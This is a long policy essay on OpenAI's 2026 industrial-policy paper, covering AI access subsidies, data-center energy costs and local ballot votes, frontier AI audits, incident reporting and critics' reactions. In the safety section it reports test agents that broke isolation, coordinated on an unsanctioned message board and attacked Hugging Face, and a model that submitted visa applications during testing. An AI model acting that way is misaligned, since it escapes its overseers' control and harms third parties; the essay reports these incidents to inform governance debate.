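Besides safety nets for people who have lost work, OpenAI proposed a "Right to AI", support for new small businesses and a network of laboratories to help more people earn a living with AI. All three depend on data centers, which depend on the power grid. The public has since had the most direct say over the grid.

### What a right to AI would require

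OpenAI wants governments to treat access to AI as "foundational for participation in the modern economy" (quoted in *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*). It compares this to efforts to spread literacy and to bring electricity and the internet to remote places. A basic level of AI would be free or cheap, and people would be trained to use it. Lehane (2025) made the same proposal about seven months earlier in *To get AI right, it should be a right*. His version covered useful free tools but not the most advanced systems, and let people take their data and preferences to another provider.

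A right to AI access would mean little unless someone had a duty to provide it. A law would have to specify who provides the service, what minimum standard it must meet and who pays for it, as the main American subsidies for phone and internet service do.

| Program | Who provides the service | What people get | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeline, since 1985 | Approved phone and internet companies | $9.25 a month off the bill for low-income households | Phone customers, through a fee |
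| E-Rate, since the late 1990s | Companies that schools and libraries choose | 20 to 90 percent off internet service | The same fee |
| Affordable Connectivity Program, 2021–2024 | Participating internet companies | Usually up to $30 a month off the bill | Taxpayers |
| Right to AI | Not stated | A basic level of AI and training | Not stated |

The Affordable Connectivity Program, which discounted internet service, had about 23 million households enrolled when its money ran out and Congress did not renew it. Lifeline has lasted four decades because it is funded by a dedicated fee on phone revenue, though that fee now exceeds 30 percent of the revenue it applies to. A right to AI that depended on yearly votes in Congress could disappear as quickly as the internet discount did.

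The minimum standard would be even harder to settle. Regulators took nine years to raise the download speed that counts as broadband from 25 to 100 megabits per second, and AI changes much faster. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper for G20 ministers, estimates that the share of sampled Codex users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose from almost zero to over 25 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. The estimate counts requests whether or not the agent completed them. Still, a chatbot with a daily message limit would have been a reasonable minimum in 2025 but now looks meager compared with an agent that can take on a day's work.

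### Who uses AI and who pays for it

Basic access is already widespread. OpenAI said in August 2026 that ChatGPT had 1 billion users, and in September it reported more than 2 million business customers, twice as many as a year earlier. About 6 percent of weekly users had a subscription in the spring. Subscribers, businesses and investors cover the cost of serving everyone else, and OpenAI has also begun selling advertising.

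Utilities have long worked in a similar way. Aspen Digital's *Expanding Access to Public AI Models* (2025) points out that nearly every American utility used customer revenue to extend service to rural areas. But a utility is usually legally required to serve everyone in its territory at prices a regulator approves, whereas OpenAI can reduce its free service whenever it likes.

Some governments have arranged access directly. Estonia agreed in 2025 to give upper secondary students a school version of ChatGPT, and US federal agencies could buy a business version for $1 each for a year. Altman and Britain's technology secretary discussed premium access for the whole country, but the idea went no further. The Guardian reported that it could have cost up to £2 billion, or about £29 per resident. An agency or school that builds its work around one company's product at a low introductory price will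 be in a weak position to negotiate when the price goes up.

Access to AI also does not ensure equal use. Among OpenAI's business customers, all of which already had access, the companies in the top tenth of AI usage generated 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as the median company in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI attributes the gap partly to training, better connections to company data and redesigned work. It concedes that the amount of output is a poor measure of its value, but judging by these figures, the training half of the proposal may matter more than the free chatbot.

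### A startup in a box

OpenAI proposed "startup-in-a-box" support for workers who know a trade well but have never run a company. For example, a nurse who wanted to sell a scheduling service to clinics might get a small grant, a standard customer contract and shared bookkeeping, and use AI for programming and marketing.

The paper also suggests revenue-based financing, in which a business repays the lender with a share of its sales instead of a fixed monthly amount. Suppose the nurse receives $10,000 and agrees to pay 5 percent of her revenue until she has paid $13,000. With sales of $5,000 a month, she would pay $250 a month for a little over four years. In a month with no sales, she would owe nothing. This is safer for her than an ordinary loan, but the lender has to charge successful businesses enough to cover its losses on the ones that fail.

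OpenAI estimates that at least 4 million Americans have used ChatGPT to help them run, start or plan a business. The figure shows interest, but it includes both owners of established businesses and people who only have an idea, and it doesn't measure how many earned a living from their business.

Evidence from before generative AI is discouraging. Project GATE, a randomized federal experiment in the 2000s, offered free business training and counseling to people who wanted to work for themselves. It helped unemployed participants start businesses sooner, but the effect faded. In the OpenResearch study, three years of $1,000 a month did not significantly increase the number of people who started a business. AI may change this by making products cheaper to build. But a laid-off worker would still have to find customers, and competitors can buy the same tools.

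In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) calls the proposal a product pitch and complains that it gives state and federal governments no defined role. OpenAI was more specific in September, suggesting that governments offer small companies computing credits, technical help and easier access to public contracts. Public contracts would probably help most because they bring in revenue.

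### Laboratories outside the elite universities

OpenAI wants more laboratories that build AI into their experiments, so that each result informs the next test. The proposal is meant to relieve a bottleneck in testing. If an AI model suggests 1,000 promising compounds and a laboratory can test 20 a week, the testing takes almost a year, and a better model that suggests 5,000 would only lengthen the queue. Some of these laboratories would be in places such as community colleges and hospitals, so that the work is "not concentrated in a small number of elite institutions", as The Decoder quotes the paper.

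In an earlier submission to the White House science office, OpenAI focused on researchers' access to computing power, which it compared to particle accelerators and telescopes. Adding laboratories is an improvement, because chemists need experiments to find out whether a compound is toxic. But automated equipment is expensive and needs technicians, and if the laboratories are spread out, a machine that a large center would run day and night might sit idle at a small college. Colleges could share machines, let researchers book them remotely, and train local students to maintain them.

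Two of OpenAI's August grants relate to this idea, though neither will fund a test of an automated laboratory. Brazil's institute for pure and applied mathematics will study what engineering help, training and computing power researchers need for access to AI to produce useful science. A São Paulo hospital will test a system for organizing patients' records, using artificial or anonymized data.

### Public money for power lines

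American companies completed 888 miles of high-voltage lines in 2024, down from nearly 4,000 in 2013 (Shreve, Zimmerman and colleagues, *Fewer New Miles*, 2025). In a filing to the federal energy regulator, OpenAI cited a government estimate that transmission capacity must roughly double by 2050.

OpenAI's paper suggests that governments use investment credits, subsidies or equity stakes to make new power lines cheaper to finance. Repaying $1 billion for a line over 30 years would cost its owner about $89 million a year at 8 percent interest and $65 million at 5 percent. Public backing that lowered the rate from 8 to 5 percent would therefore save electricity customers about $24 million a year. But lenders would accept the lower rate because the government had taken on some of their risk, so taxpayers could lose money if the expected data centers never opened.

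OpenAI wanted to protect taxpayers from such losses but did not explain how. The government could require private investors to put in $300 million and absorb the first losses. Public money would then be at risk only if the line lost more than 30 percent of its value. Investors would charge for taking that risk, which would reduce the savings.

Cheaper finance would not settle disputes over where lines go. A planned 70-mile line would carry power south from Pennsylvania into Maryland and northern Virginia, where many data centers are. CSIS's *Strategic Thinking on Electric Transmission in the Age of AI* describes local opposition and a Maryland governor who doubts that the state will benefit. Maryland's regulators must approve the line. OpenAI suggests a "narrow federal authority" to speed up lines between regions when the lines are in the national interest, which could mean overruling a state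 like Maryland. Overruling the state would get the line built sooner, but the people living beside it would lose their main way of bargaining for compensation.

### How a data center can raise household bills

OpenAI also wants data centers to "pay their own way on energy", as The Decoder quotes the paper, so that households don't cover part of the cost. Whether households subsidize a data center depends on how the utility divides its costs among its customers.

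A hypothetical utility serves a million households. Its lines and power plants cost $900 million a year. Households pay 60 percent of that, or $540 each, and businesses pay the rest. A data center then increases demand by a fifth, and the utility spends another $300 million a year on new lines and plants to serve it. Under ordinary rates, everyone pays in proportion to use. The data center uses a sixth of the electricity, so it pays a sixth of the $1.2 billion total, or $200 million. The other customers pay the remaining $100 million of new costs.

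A separate tariff, meaning a set of prices and conditions only for very large users, can charge the data center the full $300 million and require minimum payments if the center closes early. The last row of the table assumes a minimum of 85 percent.

| Situation | Data center pays | Other customers pay | Each household pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $0 | $900 million | $540 |
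| Open, ordinary rates | $200 million | $1,000 million | $600 |
| Open, separate tariff | $300 million | $900 million | $540 |
| Closed early, ordinary rates | $0 | $1,200 million | $720 |
| Closed early, separate tariff | $255 million | $945 million | $567 |

A data center can also lower bills. If the utility had spare capacity and needed only $100 million of new equipment, the data center would pay about $167 million under ordinary rates, and each household's bill would fall by $40. OpenAI told the energy regulator that expanding the grid could reduce household costs. That is true where capacity is cheap to add, but much less likely where utilities are short of power.

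A tariff does not protect households from higher market prices. In PJM, the grid that serves 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, the price paid to power plants for being available rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt-day in one year. Households pay that price too, and the market's independent monitor blamed the increase mainly on data centers. To cover all the costs it causes, a data center would also have to add enough new power supply to meet its demand.

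### Pledges and utility rules

In January 2026, shortly after Microsoft made a similar pledge, OpenAI had promised that its planned Stargate data centers would either fund new power plants, lines and storage or pay for the grid upgrades they required, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Paying for grid upgrades might not change the data centers' effect on market electricity prices.

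President Trump announced a similar pledge with leading technology companies in March and expanded it on July 23 to include 23 governors and at least 187 companies, 55 of them utilities. Trump promised that utility bills would fall. However, the pledge is not binding and the savings are unclear (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*).

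Utility rules are binding. Since 2025, the utility AEP Ohio has required new data centers above 25 megawatts in its territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many developers had never been sure they would build. In September the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit the costs that data centers shift to other customers. Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing.

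### The votes of November 3

On April 7, the day after OpenAI published its paper, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require public approval for large tax-financed development deals. A $15 billion campus planned for the city, which OpenAI and Oracle would operate, would need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts, according to Ballotpedia.

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). All but one went against the industry. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers outright, and four others banned those above 25 megawatts. Janesville, Wisconsin, where a developer had proposed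 an $8 billion campus on the site of a former General Motors plant, will require a public vote on any project there costing more than $450 million. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory, and 41 local votes cannot stop construction elsewhere. Citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, so the measures were concentrated in places where opponents were already organized. But opposition extends beyond those places. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

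Electricity bills were a major reason voters rejected data centers. An organizer in northern Florida said people brought up bills and data centers at almost every door (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). They also worried about water, noise, air pollution and land, which no electricity tariff addresses. Ohio had one of the country's best-known data center tariffs for more than a year before the vote, and still became the center of the opposition. Covering its own energy costs may be the least a developer has to offer, and some towns may refuse whatever the offer.

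### Who gains from wider access?

Salvaggio objects that OpenAI is asking governments to subsidize both the use of AI and the infrastructure it runs on. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* contrasts this with rural electrification in the 1930s, when the government stepped in because private companies would not serve farms. (It mostly lent money to farmer-owned cooperatives.) OpenAI, however, already gives its basic product away and wants more people to use it.

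A $20 monthly subscription for each of about 260 million American adults would cost $62 billion a year at list price, roughly two and a half times OpenAI's annualized revenue in the spring. Many of those adults are content with a free chatbot and would gain little from a paid one.

Unequal access is still a problem. A student with no home internet connection cannot use even a free chatbot, and a small company that cannot afford capable agents may lose business to a large one that can. Vincent adds in *People-first policy ideas* that people who understand AI can choose products more carefully and bargain better over how companies use their data. They do not have to become OpenAI's customers to benefit in this way.

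Governments could pay for what companies do not already provide: internet connections, training in schools and libraries, and computing power for researchers. If they subsidized AI itself, they could give people credit to spend with any provider, including on open-weight models. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that OpenAI opposed mainly over its safety rules, proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. OpenAI's September paper supports competition between providers and the freedom to switch. A subsidy on those terms would still enlarge the market for AI, but OpenAI would have to compete for its share.

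## Audits, incident reports and other safety proposals

The second part of OpenAI's paper covers dangers including criminals misusing AI, governments using it undemocratically, and "misaligned systems evading human control", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026). A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Taxes, benefits and cheaper electricity would not reduce these dangers. The proposals for audits and incident reports have advanced the most since April, because states have begun to require them.

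### Audits for a few companies

OpenAI's summary suggests developing standards, building a network of auditors and preparing "for a future where" a narrow set of models needs audits before and after release. OpenAI did not ask for compulsory audits immediately. According to The Decoder, the requirements would cover "only a small number of companies and the most advanced models", especially models that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. They would not apply to a startup that builds a booking service on another company's model.

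This limit is sensible only as long as the dangerous models are also the newest ones, because a model that could help with a cyberattack can still do so after a better one is released. An audit rule would work better if it applied to all models above a fixed level of danger, even if that eventually brought in more companies.

The most detailed plan for such audits comes from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded an institute in January to promote them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage and more than 30 coauthors argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors need access to confidential information and should examine the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses internally. They define levels of assurance so that readers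 know how much an audit can establish. They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

OpenAI's version is narrower because it ties audits to a model's release. Companies use new models internally before customers get them, and a model that never goes on sale might never trigger an audit.

### Reports of incidents and near misses

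OpenAI also suggested that companies report failures, misuse and near misses to a designated authority, for learning and prevention rather than punishment. Near misses would include cases where a model showed "concerning internal reasoning" or unexpected abilities but did no harm. Public databases of AI incidents mostly record harm from products already in use, so they leave out these cases.

Aviation has a similar system. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. Copying this for AI would be harder because there are so few frontier companies. A description of an unusual failure might identify the company even without naming it, and rivals could learn something about its models.

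In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Common Dreams reported that experts considered the incident a classic example of misalignment. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

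California's frontier AI law, SB 53, might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's proposal on near misses would cover more than the law.

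### What the state laws and the White House Accord require

The table compares OpenAI's proposals with three state laws and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Details of the state laws come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | Who it covers | Outside audits | Incident reports | Legal force |
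|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper | A few companies with the most advanced models | Before and after release, at some future point | Incidents, misuse and near misses; no deadline | None |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Not required | Within 15 days | Law since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Not required | Within 72 hours | Law from January 1, 2027 |
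| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Every year from 2028 | Required | Law from the start of 2027 |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | Not among its commitments | Voluntary |

OpenAI is well above the revenue threshold, so California already requires it to report incidents. Compulsory audits are still more than a year away. The fines are small for a company of this size. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation. At its spring revenue, OpenAI earned that much about every 22 minutes. Lawsuits may worry the company more. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

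The laws have also made companies publish more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and how it investigates and reports critical safety incidents. OpenAI describes it as "focused on specific regulatory obligations".

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the Accord asks companies for four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI also signed.

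On December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" to hold the board committee's first review by the January date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

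The Accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Its auditors report to the company's board, so a critical audit could stay private. Still, the Accord could bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

The federal government has separately pressed companies to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the government's AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their models, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Emil Michael, a defense official, is to build a system that warns the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

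### Which rules OpenAI supported

SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. OpenAI argued that the bill threatened the growth of AI and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Tech Policy Press and Salvaggio cite OpenAI's opposition as a reason to doubt the paper's safety proposals. The doubt is fair, though SB 1047 would also have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm, and a company could object to that while accepting audits.

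OpenAI has been friendlier to later laws, especially once they had passed. In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal testing agreements or the European Union's code of practice instead of separate state rules. In December 2025, Lehane welcomed New York's RAISE Act after the governor signed it, although a super PAC that Brockman helped fund was campaigning against the bill's sponsor.

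By June 2026 OpenAI was recommending these state laws as a model for Congress. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls the states "valuable laboratories" and proposes a national framework based on their work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains that this "reverse federalism" would copy SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's then-pending SB 315 into federal law and then override the states.

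A single national standard would spare companies from meeting different deadlines in different states and would protect people in states with no such law. But states could no longer respond if the federal rules proved too weak. Illinois added compulsory audits to what California had done, and might not have been able to if Congress had already copied California's law and preempted other state laws. Congress could let states add stricter rules by treating the federal rules as a minimum.

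OpenAI later urged Congress to act before it adjourned, saying "we cannot let the perfect become the enemy of the good". It again wanted the rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories.

### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI's June plan would require federal testing of the most capable models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would run the tests and recommend safeguards, but "not approve or block deployments", according to a summary of OpenAI's wording in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A company could therefore release a model even if CAISI found that it gave serious help to hackers. The plan still goes further than the voluntary testing that OpenAI proposed in 2025.

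The government already had early access to some models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order on June 2 set up a nominally voluntary testing program.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay whose author stresses that the views are not OpenAI's, argues that the program works in practice like compulsory licensing. The essay reports that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. If so, officials were already using a power that OpenAI's plan would deny them, and doing so without published criteria. In September, Americans for Responsible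 Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the program's rules. A delay to a release would be easier to challenge under a law that gave officials limited power to impose it, with stated reasons and a right of appeal, than if officials requested it privately.

### Released models and AI-generated content

An audit cannot help much once a dangerous model is circulating. If a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public, anyone can copy them, and deleting the original doesn't delete the copies. OpenAI's containment playbooks would set out a coordinated response in advance, like the plans hospitals and governments make for epidemics. They might specify who contacts the companies that host copies, who warns likely targets and which agency is in charge. This could slow the spread and limit the damage, but probably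 could not remove every copy.

OpenAI also wanted governments to use their purchases, technical standards and insurance rules to help create "competitive safety markets". For example, if insurers charged less to companies with good defenses, other companies would have a financial reason to improve theirs. But insurers would need to estimate how likely an attack is, and there is little history on which to base estimates for the worst attacks.

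The "AI trust stack" would track where AI-generated content and actions come from. A news photo could carry a signed record of the camera and software that produced it, and an AI agent that orders $20,000 of supplies could carry proof of who authorized it. The second use is more promising because a supplier can refuse an order that lacks proof, whereas someone spreading a fake photo can strip out the record. OpenAI wanted these systems to avoid blanket surveillance, so they could not keep a central log of everything people do with AI.

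### Checks on companies and governments

OpenAI encouraged frontier companies to adopt legal forms with public-interest duties, such as OpenAI's own form, the public benefit corporation. This form is a weak protection by itself, because in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a company for neglecting its public benefit.

OpenAI's restructuring agreements are stricter than its policy proposals. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, the company must consider only its mission when it makes safety and security decisions, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release. Nearly a year later, the campaign found "limited evidence" that the nonprofit was trying to carry out its oversight role.

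Besides ordinary shareholders, employees paid in shares and the large technology companies that supply computing power can put pressure on a company's mission. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls these two groups "superstakeholders". When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The nonprofit board had the legal power to choose the chief executive but could not use it without losing the company's workforce.

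The paper also addresses the risk of insiders taking control of a powerful model. It proposes protecting model weights and training systems, checking models for "hidden loyalties", and monitoring high-risk uses so that no "individual or internal faction" could quietly gain power. A model with a hidden loyalty would seem normal to most users but secretly favor one person or group. This risk is a good reason for outside audits, since the insiders who most need checking may run the company's internal reviews.

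OpenAI wanted clear rules for how governments use AI and especially high standards of reliability and safety. It also suggested updating the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. If an official uses AI to decide which benefit claims to investigate, the prompts and answers could show how the official chose. The government would have to decide which of these logs count as official records and how long to keep them. Many would contain applicants' private information, which agencies would need to remove before releasing the logs.

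### Public input and international cooperation

OpenAI did not want engineers and executives alone to decide how AI should behave. It asked developers to publish specifications for their models' behavior, and governments to create ways for representative public input to shape those specifications. OpenAI already publishes one. The proposal would be much stronger if a company also had to explain publicly why it rejected any recommendations, which is harder than asking for them.

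OpenAI suggested an international network of AI institutes, similar to one that ten governments and the European Union had agreed to build in May 2024. OpenAI thinks its network could grow into an international framework comparable to existing security bodies. The network could warn governments about a dangerous model, but it could not make a company withdraw the model until governments gave it that power.

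### The November proposal for limits

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman went beyond the April paper and proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal revives their 2023 idea of limiting the yearly growth of AI capability.

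The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, while a better model that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of about 5. Companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity on the same text until their safeguards were ready.

Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it may be a poor guide to danger. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate, but he objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, to make the model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan warned that a limit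 on perplexity would push companies toward that kind of training. Limits based on what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network, would take longer to test but would track the danger more closely.

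## Reactions in April and May 2026

OpenAI released the paper when public opinion was turning against AI. A week earlier, Quinnipiac University (2026) had reported that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent a year before. In a December 2025 survey that the advocacy group Climate Power (2026) published, only 27 percent had at least some trust in technology companies to do the right thing with AI. Reviewers therefore gave as much attention to OpenAI as to its proposals. Outsiders cannot observe the company's motives, but they can check the paper's text and compare several critics' predictions about the company's conduct with later events.

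### An interested party

Lucia Velasco, a senior economist at the Inter-American Development Bank and a former head of AI policy at a United Nations technology office, called OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out" in Goldman's report on the day of release. She thought the proposals would leave the company a great deal of freedom, under constraints it had largely helped to define, and she worried that the company that started the conversation would also finish it. But she didn't want people to dismiss the paper. She said that most governments still treated AI as a technology problem when it was a structural change in the economy, and that the paper was useful for setting an agenda.

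The text partly supports her. Subsidized access to AI, help for AI-based startups, AI-equipped laboratories and a larger power grid would all bring AI companies customers or infrastructure. OpenAI listed several ways to finance the grid but left how to fund the Public Wealth Fund to later talks. But higher taxes on capital, audits and incident reports would burden OpenAI or its owners, and a company interested only in advertising could have left them out.

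OpenAI's interest in the policies it proposed is a reason to check them, and economists outside the company had already reached some of the same conclusions. In 2020, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo recommended shifting taxes from labor to capital, and in 2025, Marinescu proposed insurance for workers displaced by AI.

A university librarian in Australia who writes Hybrid Horizons thought the paper was both sincere and strategic. On this reading, OpenAI was worried about disruption and also wanted to define the range of acceptable policies before governments or the public did. Fortune was more generous and compared the paper to an alarm bell, but it relied on an argument from Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, that AI could automate 80 percent of current jobs by 2030.

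OpenAI's later actions partly address Velasco's criticism. The company never published the responses it received from the public. But in August it gave grants to organizations with varied politics that were free to challenge the proposals, although OpenAI chose the recipients.

### Old ideas and missing mechanisms

Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on AI policy in 2023 and 2024, had heard most of the proposals before. She told Goldman that the Senate held nine sessions on AI policy in those years and that "all of this was already said". The passages on AI literacy and worker voice reminded her of reports from UNESCO or the OECD. She gave OpenAI credit for writing the ideas down and did not think they were wrong, but she thought the paper lacked any way of carrying them out.

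*No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, an essay by a writer who has spent a career in AI and strongly supports the technology, makes the same complaint in more detail. OpenAI named no congressional committee, no bill that could include its proposals and no plan to pay for them. The essay argues that each proposal matches either legislation that had already failed or a concept that never got beyond a white paper. The 32-hour week, for example, has never had a floor vote.

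That history is less damaging than it sounds. A bill can fail for lack of votes even if the policy would work. The essay concedes that the robot tax had no bill, and Representative Casar introduced something close to one four months later. Vincent, a researcher who was enthusiastic about the paper, also noted that many of the proposals already had policy work behind them, and sometimes empirical results. Alaska's dividend and the American wage insurance program are examples.

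The criticism that the paper lacks mechanisms is fair, as any reader can confirm. OpenAI defended the paper by saying it only wanted to start a discussion, but Altman had the same aim in 2021 and still gave tax rates. Other people may still work out the mechanisms, and several of the August grants fund attempts to do so.

### "Regulatory nihilism"

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote on X that the paper's ideas were fundamental changes to society that would take enormous political effort, so they would not simply emerge as an alternative to regulation. He concluded that the paper was communications work "to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

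In *Big Tech is writing a New Deal, so where is our government?*, Kevin Callinan of the Irish trade union Fórsa explained how such cover could work. He argued that a public wealth fund is far harder to pass than sensible safety standards, and that "the harder the ask, the longer the delay", during which AI companies would operate without constraint. The claim in OpenAI's announcement that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" fits this theory, because a legislator who believed it might neglect the modest rules that could pass.

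But OpenAI also proposed some modest rules. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told Goldman that the paper was a real improvement on earlier OpenAI documents, which he found "even more floaty and high-level". He liked the ideas on audits, incident reports and limits on how governments use AI. None of these needs a new social contract, and states have begun to require the first two. Callinan's argument about delay is therefore weak against the safety proposals, though it is strong against the wealth fund and the taxes.

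Calvin had personal reasons for caution, since OpenAI had sent him a subpoena in 2025 after he supported a California AI bill. He told Nguyen (2026, *OpenAI made economic proposals*) that the company's engagement on policy had been "abysmal". He believed the people behind the paper, who came mainly from technical safety research, meant well, but he doubted they would still be involved once the lobbying began. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wondered whether they would become disenchanted and leave, as earlier OpenAI employees had. Several people Nguyen spoke to nevertheless thought the paper was good for AI governance overall. Critics told her it would be worth little unless OpenAI used its political influence to deliver on it.

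Leicht suggested a similar test, writing that a better version of the project would redirect the AI industry's political money and lobbying skills toward this agenda. OpenAI did support a limited federal safety law in June, but it has done less on the economic proposals. It did not answer when Fortune asked in late summer about the taxes before Congress, though it could easily have said then if it only wanted a better-designed one.

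### Superintelligence as a sales pitch

Salvaggio, who called the paper a "policymercial", also argued that OpenAI had moved the discussion away from its existing products and toward "imaginary problems" that would arrive only with superintelligence, and that preparing for them would conveniently require the infrastructure OpenAI wanted to build. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* similarly objected that OpenAI treated superintelligence as already on its way, which left policymakers to take the company's advice or suffer the consequences. It described such warnings as "bizarro marketing" and pointed out that calling AI an economic necessity is a good way to gain subscribers.

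The word "imaginary" now looks wrong, because OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face three months later, a limited case of the loss of control that the paper warned about. The paper's warning could be correct even if it also helped sales.

The objection that the paper presents superintelligence as inevitable is stronger. None of its 20 proposals would limit how fast AI may advance. Altman and Brockman later proposed such limits and treated never building superintelligence as an option, but the April paper gave no indication that this option existed.

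Salvaggio also suspected that OpenAI wanted the public to pay for safety research the company had neglected. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. According to Salvaggio, the team received 1 to 2 percent, on aging hardware, before Altman oversaw its dissolution. This is a good reason to distrust the company's promises about its own research, but a weak argument against government testing, which is useful because a company may do too little.

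### Was the paper aimed at Democrats?

The paper appeared seven months before the midterm elections. The New Republic thought it read like the platform of a "softly left-wing congressional candidate" and would be convenient for OpenAI to point to if Democrats won. The magazine doubted that the company's lobbyists would ever campaign for social democratic programs. It also saw the paper as a dare to Democrats, some of whom were calling for a pause on data centers, to stand in the way of progress.

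The proposals lean left. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* compares them to Bernie Sanders's agenda and finds them politically incoherent, because OpenAI had aligned itself with an administration that opposed nearly all of them. However, Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* describes them as a mix of progressive and free-market ideas. Faster approval of power lines and benefits that aren't tied to an employer appeal to many Republicans, and President Trump had ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025.

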